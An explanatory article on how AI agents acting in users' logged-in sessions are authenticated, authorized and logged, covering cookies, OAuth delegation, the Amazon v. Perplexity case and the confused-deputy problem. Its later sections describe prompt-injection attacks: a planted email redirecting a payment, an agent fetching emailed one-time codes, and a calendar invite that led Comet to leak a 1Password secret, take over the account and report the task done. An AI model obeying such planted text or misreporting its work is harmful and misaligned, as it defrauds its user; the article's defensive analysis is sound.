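# Permissions, credentials and audit logging for software acting inside user sessions

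## Sessions, permissions and credentials: the basic notions

Assistants built on large language models can now read mail, shop, fill in forms and change settings inside accounts where a person has already logged in. Such software is usually called an agent, meaning a program that chooses and carries out actions for a user. Letting an agent into someone's accounts raises questions that computer security has dealt with for decades, about what a program may do, which secrets it may hold and what record it leaves. An agent is neither a person nor a program with fixed instructions, but the existing answers mostly assume that one or the other produced each request.

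Mara, an invented user, has logged in to her mail, her bank and her electricity supplier. She asks an assistant to pay the supplier's bill of €84.20 and send the receipt to her accountant. This small task involves three separate logins, moves money and sends a document to someone else.

### What the bank checks

If Mara pays the bill herself, without the assistant, she types her password on the bank's login page. The bank's server checks it and sends her browser a short string to store, called a cookie. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the successor to the 2011 cookie standard, gives the example of a server sending the string SID=31d4d96e407aad42, which the browser then returns with each later request. The web needs something like a cookie because HTTP, the protocol between browsers and servers, is mostly stateless, which means each request arrives by itself and the server needs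 a way to connect it to the earlier login.

The string is a session identifier. It has no meaning of its own, but the server uses it to look up the record that identifies Mara's account and shows that she logged in at 14:00. The session is the period in which the bank accepts requests with this identifier without asking for her password again. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, gave two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, though banks tend to end sessions much sooner.

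Mara now opens the payment form, enters the supplier's account number and the amount, and presses the button. Her browser sends a request made up of an address at the bank, the contents of the form and the cookie, which the browser adds without her doing anything. The server looks up the identifier, finds a live session, checks that the account holds enough money and pays. (Many banks also want a one-time code from the customer's phone for some payments. Assume that this one lets €84.20 to a familiar payee through without it.)

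The bank never checked who or what filled in the form. If the assistant had been working in the same browser, the bank would have received the same address, fields and cookie. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) makes this point about browser agents generally: the service receives only a valid session, so it authenticates each of the agent's requests as the user's. A site can try to guess from other signs that software is at work, and some sites block automated browsers, but the cookie check doesn't help with either.

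Security researchers call this ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes without the program specifying which grant it is using. The browser attaches the bank's cookie because the request is going to the bank, regardless of what the request would do. Barth described cookies as "a form of ambient authority" and traced the problem to a split between designation and authorization. The address and form designate what to act on, and the cookie authorizes the action, so one party can supply the address and form while another supplies the cookie.

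The split has long caused harm on the web. In cross-site request forgery, a page on an unrelated site makes Mara's browser submit a payment to her bank. The browser adds the cookie, and the bank matches the request to Mara's session. Sites defend against this by hiding a secret value in their genuine forms and refusing any request without it, or by marking the cookie so that browsers withhold it from requests that begin on another site. Hossen points out that a defence that ties the request to the genuine form cannot distinguish an agent's request from the user's, because the agent loads and submits the genuine form. Withholding the cookie does not help either once the agent has opened the bank's own page. Barth suggested a deeper repair that puts the secret into the address itself, so that whoever names a resource must also hold the right to it. Bingler and colleagues repeated the suggestion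 fifteen years later, with the same warning that it would not solve every problem, and cookies remain in wide use.

### Five notions that come apart

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may take the requested action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because they fail differently. If a stranger logs in to the electricity supplier's site as Mara by guessing her password, authentication has failed. If the site correctly identifies Mara, but her assistant gets one digit of the customer number wrong in the page's address, the site might show it a neighbour's bill, which the assistant may well go on to pay. In that case authentication worked, but authorization failed because the site never checked whether the bill belonged to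 Mara's account.

A permission is a rule that allows a named operation on a named resource under stated conditions, for example "one payment of up to €100 from the current account to the electricity supplier, before Friday". Authorization is the decision made by applying these rules, and it can be correct even when the rule is bad. Suppose Mara's assistant has permission to "make payments from the current account", but drops a decimal point and sends €8,420 instead of €84.20. The bank has still applied the rule exactly as written. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use the word authority only for everything that a principal may access and every effect it may produce. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a request exercises.

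Credentials are what a service accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as passwords, cookies, keys and tokens. An ordinary session cookie works for whoever presents it, and Barth warned that encrypting and signing its contents does not stop someone from using a copy in another browser. If the assistant's software writes a diagnostic file after an error and the file includes the bank's cookie, anyone who obtains the file can act in Mara's bank account until the session ends, even if the bank's rules are sensible and all its checks run.

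An audit log is a protected record of who did what, under which authority and with what result. It doesn't prevent actions by itself, but nobody can settle a dispute afterwards without it. Suppose the supplier receives €84.20 twice. The bank's log shows two payments in Mara's session, but neither she nor the bank can tell from this whether the assistant paid twice or Mara, unsure whether it had finished, paid by hand. Real products have had similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, the compliance logs for business customers included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer.

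Agents make these distinctions harder to track because they divide one person's role among several parties. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who requests a task, the component that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. When Mara pays her own bill, she requests the payment and chooses the actions, and her browser holds the cookie. When the assistant pays it for her, a model run by a company chooses the actions. Cookies offer no way to choose whether the bank sees only Mara (impersonation) or both Mara and the agent (delegation).

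### Where the agent runs and what it can reach

Products now on sale give an agent access to accounts in three main ways: through the user's own browser, a browser in the cloud, or a token for a service's programming interface. These methods differ a good deal in how much of Mara's life an error could affect.

An agent in the user's own browser can use everything the user has already opened. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser extension that can read pages, type, click links, move between pages and fill out forms "using your existing logins". According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can likewise fill out a form on a site where the user is already signed in. This arrangement is the easiest for Mara, who need not log in again, but it also gives the agent the widest access. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025)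 list what such extensions can reach: the structure of the page, the other tabs, the active sessions and, with some permissions, files on the computer. They add that an extension can inherit older consents, so a site Mara once allowed to use her camera for a video call may still have that right when an agent opens it. The agent doesn't need access to her health insurer to handle the electricity bill, but if she is logged in there, its browser is too. Administrators on Anthropic's enterprise plans can limit their staff's use of the extension to approved domains.

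OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer. It starts empty, with its own cookies, and does not use the tabs, saved passwords or existing logins of the user's own browser. When the task reaches a login page, ChatGPT pauses, and the user enters the password in a secure form that passes it straight to the remote browser, so the model does not see it. Mara would have to sign in to her bank and her supplier, and to her mail as well if the assistant uses the website for that. The agent could then reach only those accounts. By default, the agent asks before opening a new website, and OpenAI designed it to ask again before a payment. The bank's site might still block the agent, since some sites block automated browsers.

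Hiding the password protects it but does not limit what the session can do. After Mara signs in, the remote browser holds a cookie with the same ambient authority as the one on her laptop. The login stays available for later tasks until it expires or she clears the data, and a task can continue after she shuts her computer.

Some products fall between the user's own browser and an empty one. Anthropic offers a separate built-in browser for Claude that can import cookies from the user's browser site by site. Every site on the list is selected by default, with banking and email sites labelled and placed at the top, so a user who accepts the defaults also imports cookies for any banking sites listed. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that launch a fresh browser on the user's machine, with no logins but with access to local files. At the empty end of the range, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT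 sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* described a "logged out mode" for the withdrawn agent, in which it used no existing cookies and entered no account without specific approval. This mode removes the ambient authority, so the agent cannot pay Mara's bill until she lets it into an account.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent calls the service's programming interface instead of using web pages. It presents a token, a credential that the service issued for that purpose, and can reach only the operations that the token covers, at the services that accept it. With a token for sending mail, Mara's assistant could forward the receipt but could not open her bank account. The arrangement works only if the service offers such an interface. Anthropic justifies its browser extension by saying that many internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals do not connect to Claude any other way,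 and a regional electricity supplier could easily be in the same position. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app where one supports the task. ChatGPT may combine the two methods, so Mara's assistant might forward the receipt using a token and make the payment through the browser.

Most such tokens come from OAuth, the standard by which a service issues limited tokens to other software. Without it, a budgeting app that needed Mara's transactions had to ask for her bank password and log in as her. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft, lists the problems with this. The app gained far more access than it needed, a break-in at the app exposed the password, and Mara could revoke one app's access only by changing her password, which revoked access for all of them. Under OAuth, the app sends her to the bank's own authorization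 server, where she logs in and approves the request. The server gives the app a temporary code, which the app exchanges for an access token that the bank accepts with each later request. The token has a lifetime and a scope, for instance reading transactions but not making payments. Hardt and colleagues stress that OAuth is an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol, so a valid token is evidence of what Mara allowed but doesn't prove that she is present. OAuth also leaves each service to define its own scopes, so if the bank has a single scope for all payments, Mara cannot use scopes to grant anything narrower.

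The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* calls it an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. An MCP server offers a list of tools, and the agent's software calls one by name with some arguments. A bank's server might have a tool called "create payment" that takes a payee and an amount. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. Web-based servers that support it use a scheme built on OAuth, in which every request carries a token and the server must refuse tokens meant for any other server. A missing or invalid token produces error 401, and a valid token with too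 little permission produces error 403, which is roughly the distinction between authentication and authorization. Because authorization is optional, a tool's presence on the list doesn't establish that the agent may use it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it is allowed to do.

A newer proposal, WebMCP, moves the tools into the web page. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can discover the tools a supported page provides, and can use them only on that page and only while it is open.

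Agents in all these arrangements read text that other people wrote, which exposes them to prompt injection. Anthropic defines this as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or documents that try to trick an agent into acting against the user's wishes. It is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and does not always distinguish between them. Suppose an email in Mara's inbox, posing as a notice from the supplier, gives a new account number and asks automated assistants to use it for all open bills. If her assistant complies, it sends €84.20 to a stranger through a valid session, and the stranger needed only her email address, not a password or cookie. An agent that reads her mail with a token would see the same message, but a token that covers only mail would not let it pay. How often such attacks succeed depends heavily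 on the model and the safeguards around it.

### Why scripts and macros posed a smaller problem

People automated their browsers long before language models, and that automation also used ambient authority. Mara could have recorded a macro to open the supplier's page every month, copy the amount, open the bank's site and pay that amount to a stored account number. The macro would have used her cookie, and the bank could not have distinguished it from Mara.

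Anyone could have read the macro, though, and listed every action it would ever take. Shapira and colleagues contrast agents with Selenium and Puppeteer, two common browser automation tools that depend on deterministic scripts. Zhou and Zhang make the same contrast with conventional software in general, where the pattern of calls is "fixed in code", while an agent assembles its sequence of actions as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. No text on any page could have made the macro open Mara's mail, because it contained no step that did so. It would still pay whatever amount the supplier's page showed, so someone who altered the page could have altered the payment, and a redesign of the page might have made it click in the wrong places.

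The assistant has no such list. If the bill is missing from the supplier's site, it may search Mara's mail for a copy. If the supplier's session has expired, it may request a new password and fetch the reset link from her inbox. Both steps are sensible ways to get the bill paid, but Mara mentioned neither. Zhou and Zhang observe that different paths to the same goal can touch different resources, that permission for one path need not cover another, and that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Mara therefore cannot write out the exact permissions before the assistant starts, as she could for the macro. She could grant everything that any path might need, but then an assistant sent to pay an €84.20 bill would also be able to reset her passwords.

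## Who is acting: the user, the software or its maker

A bank can't use Mara's cookie to tell her apart from her assistant, so it can't rely on the cookie to let her reset her password while stopping the assistant from doing so. Other arrangements let the bank distinguish the two, and they differ in whose name the bank receives.

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the assistant impersonates Mara, it has all her rights within some setting and the bank cannot tell it apart from her. If she delegates to it, the assistant keeps its own identity and the bank knows it is representing her. The assistant can also act under its own identity alone, with rights the bank gave it directly. Mara could make equivalent arrangements with her brother by lending him her card and PIN, registering him at the bank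 as someone who may use her account, or handing him €100 in cash and letting him pay the bill himself.

When a software assistant fills in a bank's form in Mara's browser, it impersonates her, and the bank records that Mara paid €84.20 at 14:03. If Mara is allowed to transfer €5,000 a day, the assistant is too. The bank cannot block the assistant without also ending Mara's session.

With delegation, the assistant calls the bank's payment interface and presents a token that identifies both Mara and the assistant. The bank takes the money from Mara's account and records that the assistant paid on her behalf. The bank can limit the assistant to €100 a day without changing Mara's limit, or cancel the assistant's access while she stays logged in.

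Mara could let the assistant pay under its own identity by moving €100 into an account held by the assistant's provider, since software cannot legally own an account. The bank sees a payment by that company, and nothing in the request mentions Mara. The assistant cannot reach her current account, so a mistake costs her at most €100. But the supplier receives €84.20 from a company it has never dealt with, and has to use the customer number to work out whose bill the payment settles. Businesses often run software under its own identity when the work belongs to the organisation rather than to a particular employee.

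The same choice applies to the receipt. Email has supported delegation for decades. A message can list one address as its author and another as its sender, which some mail programs display as "on behalf of". If the assistant writes from Mara's open mailbox in the usual way, her accountant sees only Mara's name.

### A token that names both

The token exchange standard gives delegation a technical form. The assistant's software starts with one token that represents Mara and another that represents the assistant. It sends both to the bank's authorization server, the first as the "subject token" and the other as the "actor token". If the server's rules allow the combination, it returns a new token for use at the payment interface. Decoded, Mara's might look like this:

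```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796393400,
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
}
```

The "iss" line names the issuer, here the bank's login server, which signs the whole token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. "Aud" (audience) is the service that should accept the token. "Exp" is the expiry time in seconds from the start of 1970, here 14:10 UTC on 4 December 2026. "Scope" is the permission, in the bank's own wording. "Sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the request exercises. "Act" (actor) contains its own "sub", which identifies the software using that authority.

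Without the "act" line, the same token would be an instrument of impersonation. The standard supports both, and leaves it to each authorization server to decide which to issue and to whom. (The "act" field can also contain another "act" field, for cases where one agent passes work to another.)

The token does not specify whether "assistant.example" is a company, a product, one version of a model or the copy running on Mara's laptop, and a bank that wants to block a faulty version needs to know which. The token also does not show that Mara asked for this particular payment. If an email tricks the assistant into paying a stranger at 14:05, the bank receives a valid token naming both Mara and the assistant. The bank could still tell from the token that the assistant made the payment, which it could not tell from a cookie.

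### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that offers only web pages and cookies has no place for an "act" field. Courts are now considering who is acting on such sites, and the leading case is about shopping.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a digest of the appeal ruling, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to enter the store. Perplexity released it anyway and chose not to disclose the agent in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser to each site. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours.

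Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) describes the accusation as computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet, Perplexity's AI tool, was shopping for a real person. Under the relevant part of the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded its authorization, obtained information as a result, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

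Perplexity's users had logged in with their own passwords and asked the Assistant to shop. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes this as the account holder granting access. Amazon responded by citing *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a user's updates from several social networks on one page. With users' consent, it also used their Facebook data to send promotional messages, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized. If this rule covers agents, Mara's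 consent does little to authorize the assistant's access once her bank has written to its maker to revoke it.

District Judge Maxine Chesney accepted Amazon's argument on 9 March 2026 and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store during the lawsuit. She found it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

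At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung tested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes him as adding that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy". On 4 August 2026, the three judges rejected that analogy and vacated the injunction.

The judges first considered which computers contacted Amazon's. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by digital-rights groups and the browser maker Mozilla, had divided Comet into a browser on the user's computer, the Assistant inside that browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's. The browser keeps the password and cookie on the user's device. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the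 site. The judges found this account consistent with what both companies had told them, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

The judges held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. They relied on an earlier Supreme Court reading of "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and they took "whoever" to mean a person. On this reading, the user enters Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity does not enter them through the Assistant merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's theory, ordinary shoppers might have faced criminal liability for assisting Perplexity's access.

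*Power Ventures* did not bind the Ninth Circuit judges because the court in that case mostly examined authorization and assumed access without much analysis, as Ropes & Gray, a law firm, explains. The route also differed. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant does more than the browser extension in another Facebook case, which only collected data already on the user's screen. The California claim failed along with the federal one because the California law also concerns the person who accesses or causes the access. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges thought shoppers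 would blame the Assistant for this.

The judges gave great weight to the path a request takes and little to who chose its contents. Amazon had pointed out that Perplexity's servers are hardly passive when they direct each step inside a password-protected account. Suppose Mara delegates her €84.20 payment and a model on a company's server picks the wrong payee. Even if Mara is the one who "accesses" the bank, that doesn't settle who bears the loss. The judges left such matters open, writing that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expressly declining to address tort claims.

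They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what this means for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, the company could presumably bring claims against them. A ruling in favour of the agent's maker may move some of the legal risk onto its users.

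Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August. It argued that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, which left the ruling in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

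Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had narrowed the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

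### The same payment from a cloud browser

Suppose Mara's assistant works in a cloud browser, so the provider's computer, not hers, contacts the bank. The main technical fact behind the Ninth Circuit's ruling then no longer holds. Cooley's lawyers expect more legal risk for agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay, and Wilson Sonsini advises makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit.

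The rest of the court's reasoning could support either side. Mara still sets the task, and the agent is still a tool. But the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies, so the word that excluded the Assistant would not exclude a provider whose own computer sends the requests. Goldman raises the *Cablevision* case, in which a company recorded television programmes on its own equipment at customers' request. The court held that the customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. By that reasoning, Mara is the one accessing her bank, through a borrowed computer. A court closer to *Power Ventures* could decide that the provider is accessing the bank, using access she lent it, and then the bank's refusal might override her consent.

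Hardly anything has changed for the bank. It receives the same form and a cookie from Mara's own login, though the request comes from a different network address. It would be odd if moving the browser to a data centre, which Mara might barely notice, turned a lawful payment into a federal offence, but the ruling leaves that possible.

### Should agents announce themselves?

Amazon's deeper complaint was that it could not see the agent. In its public statement on Comet, Amazon argues that applications that buy for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon also said that concealing the agent interfered with its efforts to manage security risks (Amazon, 2025).

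A bank has similar reasons. If it knows that software made a payment, it can record this, apply a lower limit or ask Mara to confirm on her phone. It might also want to refuse all agents until it trusts them. If it does not know, it may see forms filled in faster than a person could manage from an unfamiliar address, conclude that a thief has her cookie, and lock her out. Or it may get used to this behaviour and relax the checks that would have caught a real thief.

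Users and their advocates worry most that sites will refuse their software, and Amazon has given them reason to. According to SCC Online, Amazon stated that an honest user-agent string would let it block the Assistant. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*, from aicentral, quotes Perplexity's position that a user's agent differs from a crawler or scraper because it works with the user's credentials, at the user's request and only for the user. On this view, if Mara may pay her bill, the bank has no say in which software she uses to do it.

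EFF's brief adds that a site with legal power to reject tools could reject password managers, or the screen readers that blind people depend on. It cites a 2020 letter in which Facebook threatened the makers of a small browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked. EFF also suspects a commercial motive, since agents that compare prices can send customers elsewhere. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages lends this some support. The complaint appears in Constantin's report on Muse, the assistant that Meta released in September 2026.

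Anonymity has not protected agents very well, though. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon still began blocking it on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. An agent that does not identify itself can avoid being blocked only until the site learns to recognise it, and its user may then lose their account.

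The case for disclosure is also stronger at a bank than at a shop. EFF's brief relies partly on the public being able to view most of Amazon's pages without logging in, and nothing in Mara's bank account is public. Lawmakers can also require disclosure without giving the bank a right to refuse. The European Union's Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires licensed payment companies to identify themselves to the bank each time they start a payment for a customer, and it forbids banks to discriminate against those payments without objective reasons. The rule covers only licensed companies, so it would not admit just any assistant that Mara installed.

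### Signed requests

Even an accurate user-agent string would be weak evidence, because it is plain text. A fraudster's program can copy the name of Mara's assistant, and a site that trusts the name will admit both. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted in 2025, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on it the same year.

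An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its website. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few items, including the name of the site it is visiting and the signature's start and expiry times. It sends the signature with a header that points to the operator's website. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A program without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and a signature made for one site will not work at another. OpenAI used such signatures for the now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent.

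The bank can use a valid signature to identify the operator that sent the request, but it still needs Mara's cookie or a token to show that she authorized that operator. A minimal signature also doesn't cover the contents of the form, so it doesn't prove that the operator's software asked for €84.20 rather than €8,420. The scheme suits agents in the cloud better than agents on a laptop. A provider can guard a private key in its data centre, but if it shipped the same key in every copy of a browser that runs on users' machines, such as Comet in the Amazon case, someone would soon extract it.

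### Tying the agent to its user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that connects the agent, the user and the permission. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. The scheme uses three tokens. A user token identifies Mara. An agent token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and known limitations. A delegation token refers to both, sets out what Mara allows the assistant to do and for how long, and carries a signature that the bank can check.

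This gives the bank more information than the single token above. The bank could accept Mara's delegation to one agent and reject her delegation to another whose description shows that it failed a security test. Mara will probably say "pay my electricity bill" rather than write a scope, so South and colleagues suggest turning her words into precise access rules that she can review before they apply. They prefer this to having a model interpret her sentence at each request, because the model's interpretation can vary and an attacker may be able to influence it.

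The proposal describes a design and reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence on how many mistaken payments the tokens would stop. The design also depends on trust between the parties, because the description in the agent token is only as reliable as its signer, and the bank has to decide which signers to believe. The tokens don't help on a site that accepts only a cookie.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the same problem in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards to agents, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol. NIST invited comments until 2 April on questions including how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when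 it acts on someone's behalf, and how to bind its identity to that of a human who must approve its actions.

The proposal concentrated on agents inside organisations, where one employer can issue the identities, run the login server and decide which systems accept the tokens. No single organisation fills that role for Mara, so her bank, her electricity supplier and the maker of her assistant would have to agree on whose tokens to trust. At present, the bank can keep accepting her cookie instead.

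## How strangers' text can misuse a valid permission

When a stranger's email tricks Mara's assistant into paying the wrong account, the bank still receives a valid cookie or token. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has valid authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write to files there.

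The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had a licence to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a fault in each. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to put their output elsewhere. It could reject SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and could not specify to the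 operating system which authority it was using for each file.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Barth's suggestion of putting a secret in a web address applies the same idea to the web.

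### From browsers to agents

In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the deputy, as *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* points out. In *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, Zeller and Felten (2008) showed that ING Direct, then a large American savings bank, was vulnerable to this attack. A page controlled by an attacker could make a logged-in customer's browser open a new account, add the attacker as a payee and send money, by imitating the requests that the customer's own clicks would have produced. ING Direct appears to have fixed the problem with the kind of check they recommended.

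In prompt injection, the agent is the deputy, and the permission it uses is valid. Surapani and colleagues classify the attack as a way around authorization in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the user's authority. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), where David C, one of its technical directors, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. They can't get the same guarantee from a language model, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection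 and should try to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

An assistant acting as a confused deputy can send Mara's €84.20 to a stranger even if it keeps the bank's cookie secret and has permission for only one payment of up to €100 today. Authentication and authorization both succeed because the session is Mara's and she may send €84.20 to anyone, and the bank doesn't check where the account number came from. Mara could lose the same money in other ways. A thief might copy the cookie and use it from another computer, in which case ending the session locks the thief out. Or the assistant might have more permission than it needs, so that an innocent mistake does harm without an attacker.

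### A false payee in Mara's inbox

The case for worrying about this can be set out in four steps:

1. The agent reads text that strangers can write.
2. The model does not always separate that text from its user's instructions.
3. The service accepts whatever the agent sends within the session.
4. Therefore a stranger can sometimes exercise the user's authority.

Suppose the supplier's website is down when Mara asks the assistant to pay the bill, so the assistant looks for the bill in her mail. It finds both the genuine bill and the false notice described earlier, with its new account number and request to automated assistants.

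The model's input now contains Mara's request, the bill and the false notice, all as text. The model might flag the notice's odd address to Mara. It might also treat the new number as part of the job she gave it, then open the bank's site, add the payee and send €84.20.

The bank might demand a one-time code because the payee is new. This protects Mara less than it seems to, because she is expecting to pay her electricity bill at about that time and the code arrives for the right amount. If the bank sends its codes by email, the assistant may be able to get the code without her. Researchers from the security company Zenity got Claude's browser extension to log in to accounts by waiting for such codes to arrive in the user's email, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a report from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

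Two of the premises are fairly secure. The bank accepts the payment because of how cookies work, and people do write text to divert agents, which agents then read. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Filters first picked out about 1.1 million distinct pages as worth checking. Three language models then voted on each page and classified 58,036 as containing an instruction meant to turn an agent away from its task. Because the filters chose the pages, these figures don't give a rate for the web as a whole.

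This leaves the premise about the model, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

### Inside an unlocked password manager

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on a product already in use, the Perplexity browser Comet from the Amazon case. The researchers prepared a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions for the agent further down. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, the agent opened the user's account at 1Password, a password manager, displayed a stored password and sent it to the researchers' server in an ordinary web request. It then reported that it had finished the task. In a second version, the agent changed the account's master password and obtained the secret key needed to sign in on a new device, which was enough to take over the account unless the owner had set up a further login check.

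To sign in to 1Password on a new device, a person needs both the master password and the secret key, which is a strong defence against outsiders. But in the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password site. The agent was working in that browser, so the researchers could reach the account through it without exploiting any flaw in 1Password's encryption or login.

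1Password concluded that this was not a vulnerability in its product. That position is defensible because the product did what its settings allowed. In January 2026 it nevertheless offered options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask the user before filling in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of such text, required more confirmations and let users bar the agent from chosen sites. Zenity Labs objected that users had to find and change several of these settings themselves, so anyone who kept the defaults remained exposed. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible in late 2025, but it doesn't measure how likely a similar attack is to succeed against Mara's assistant.

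### How often models follow a stranger's text

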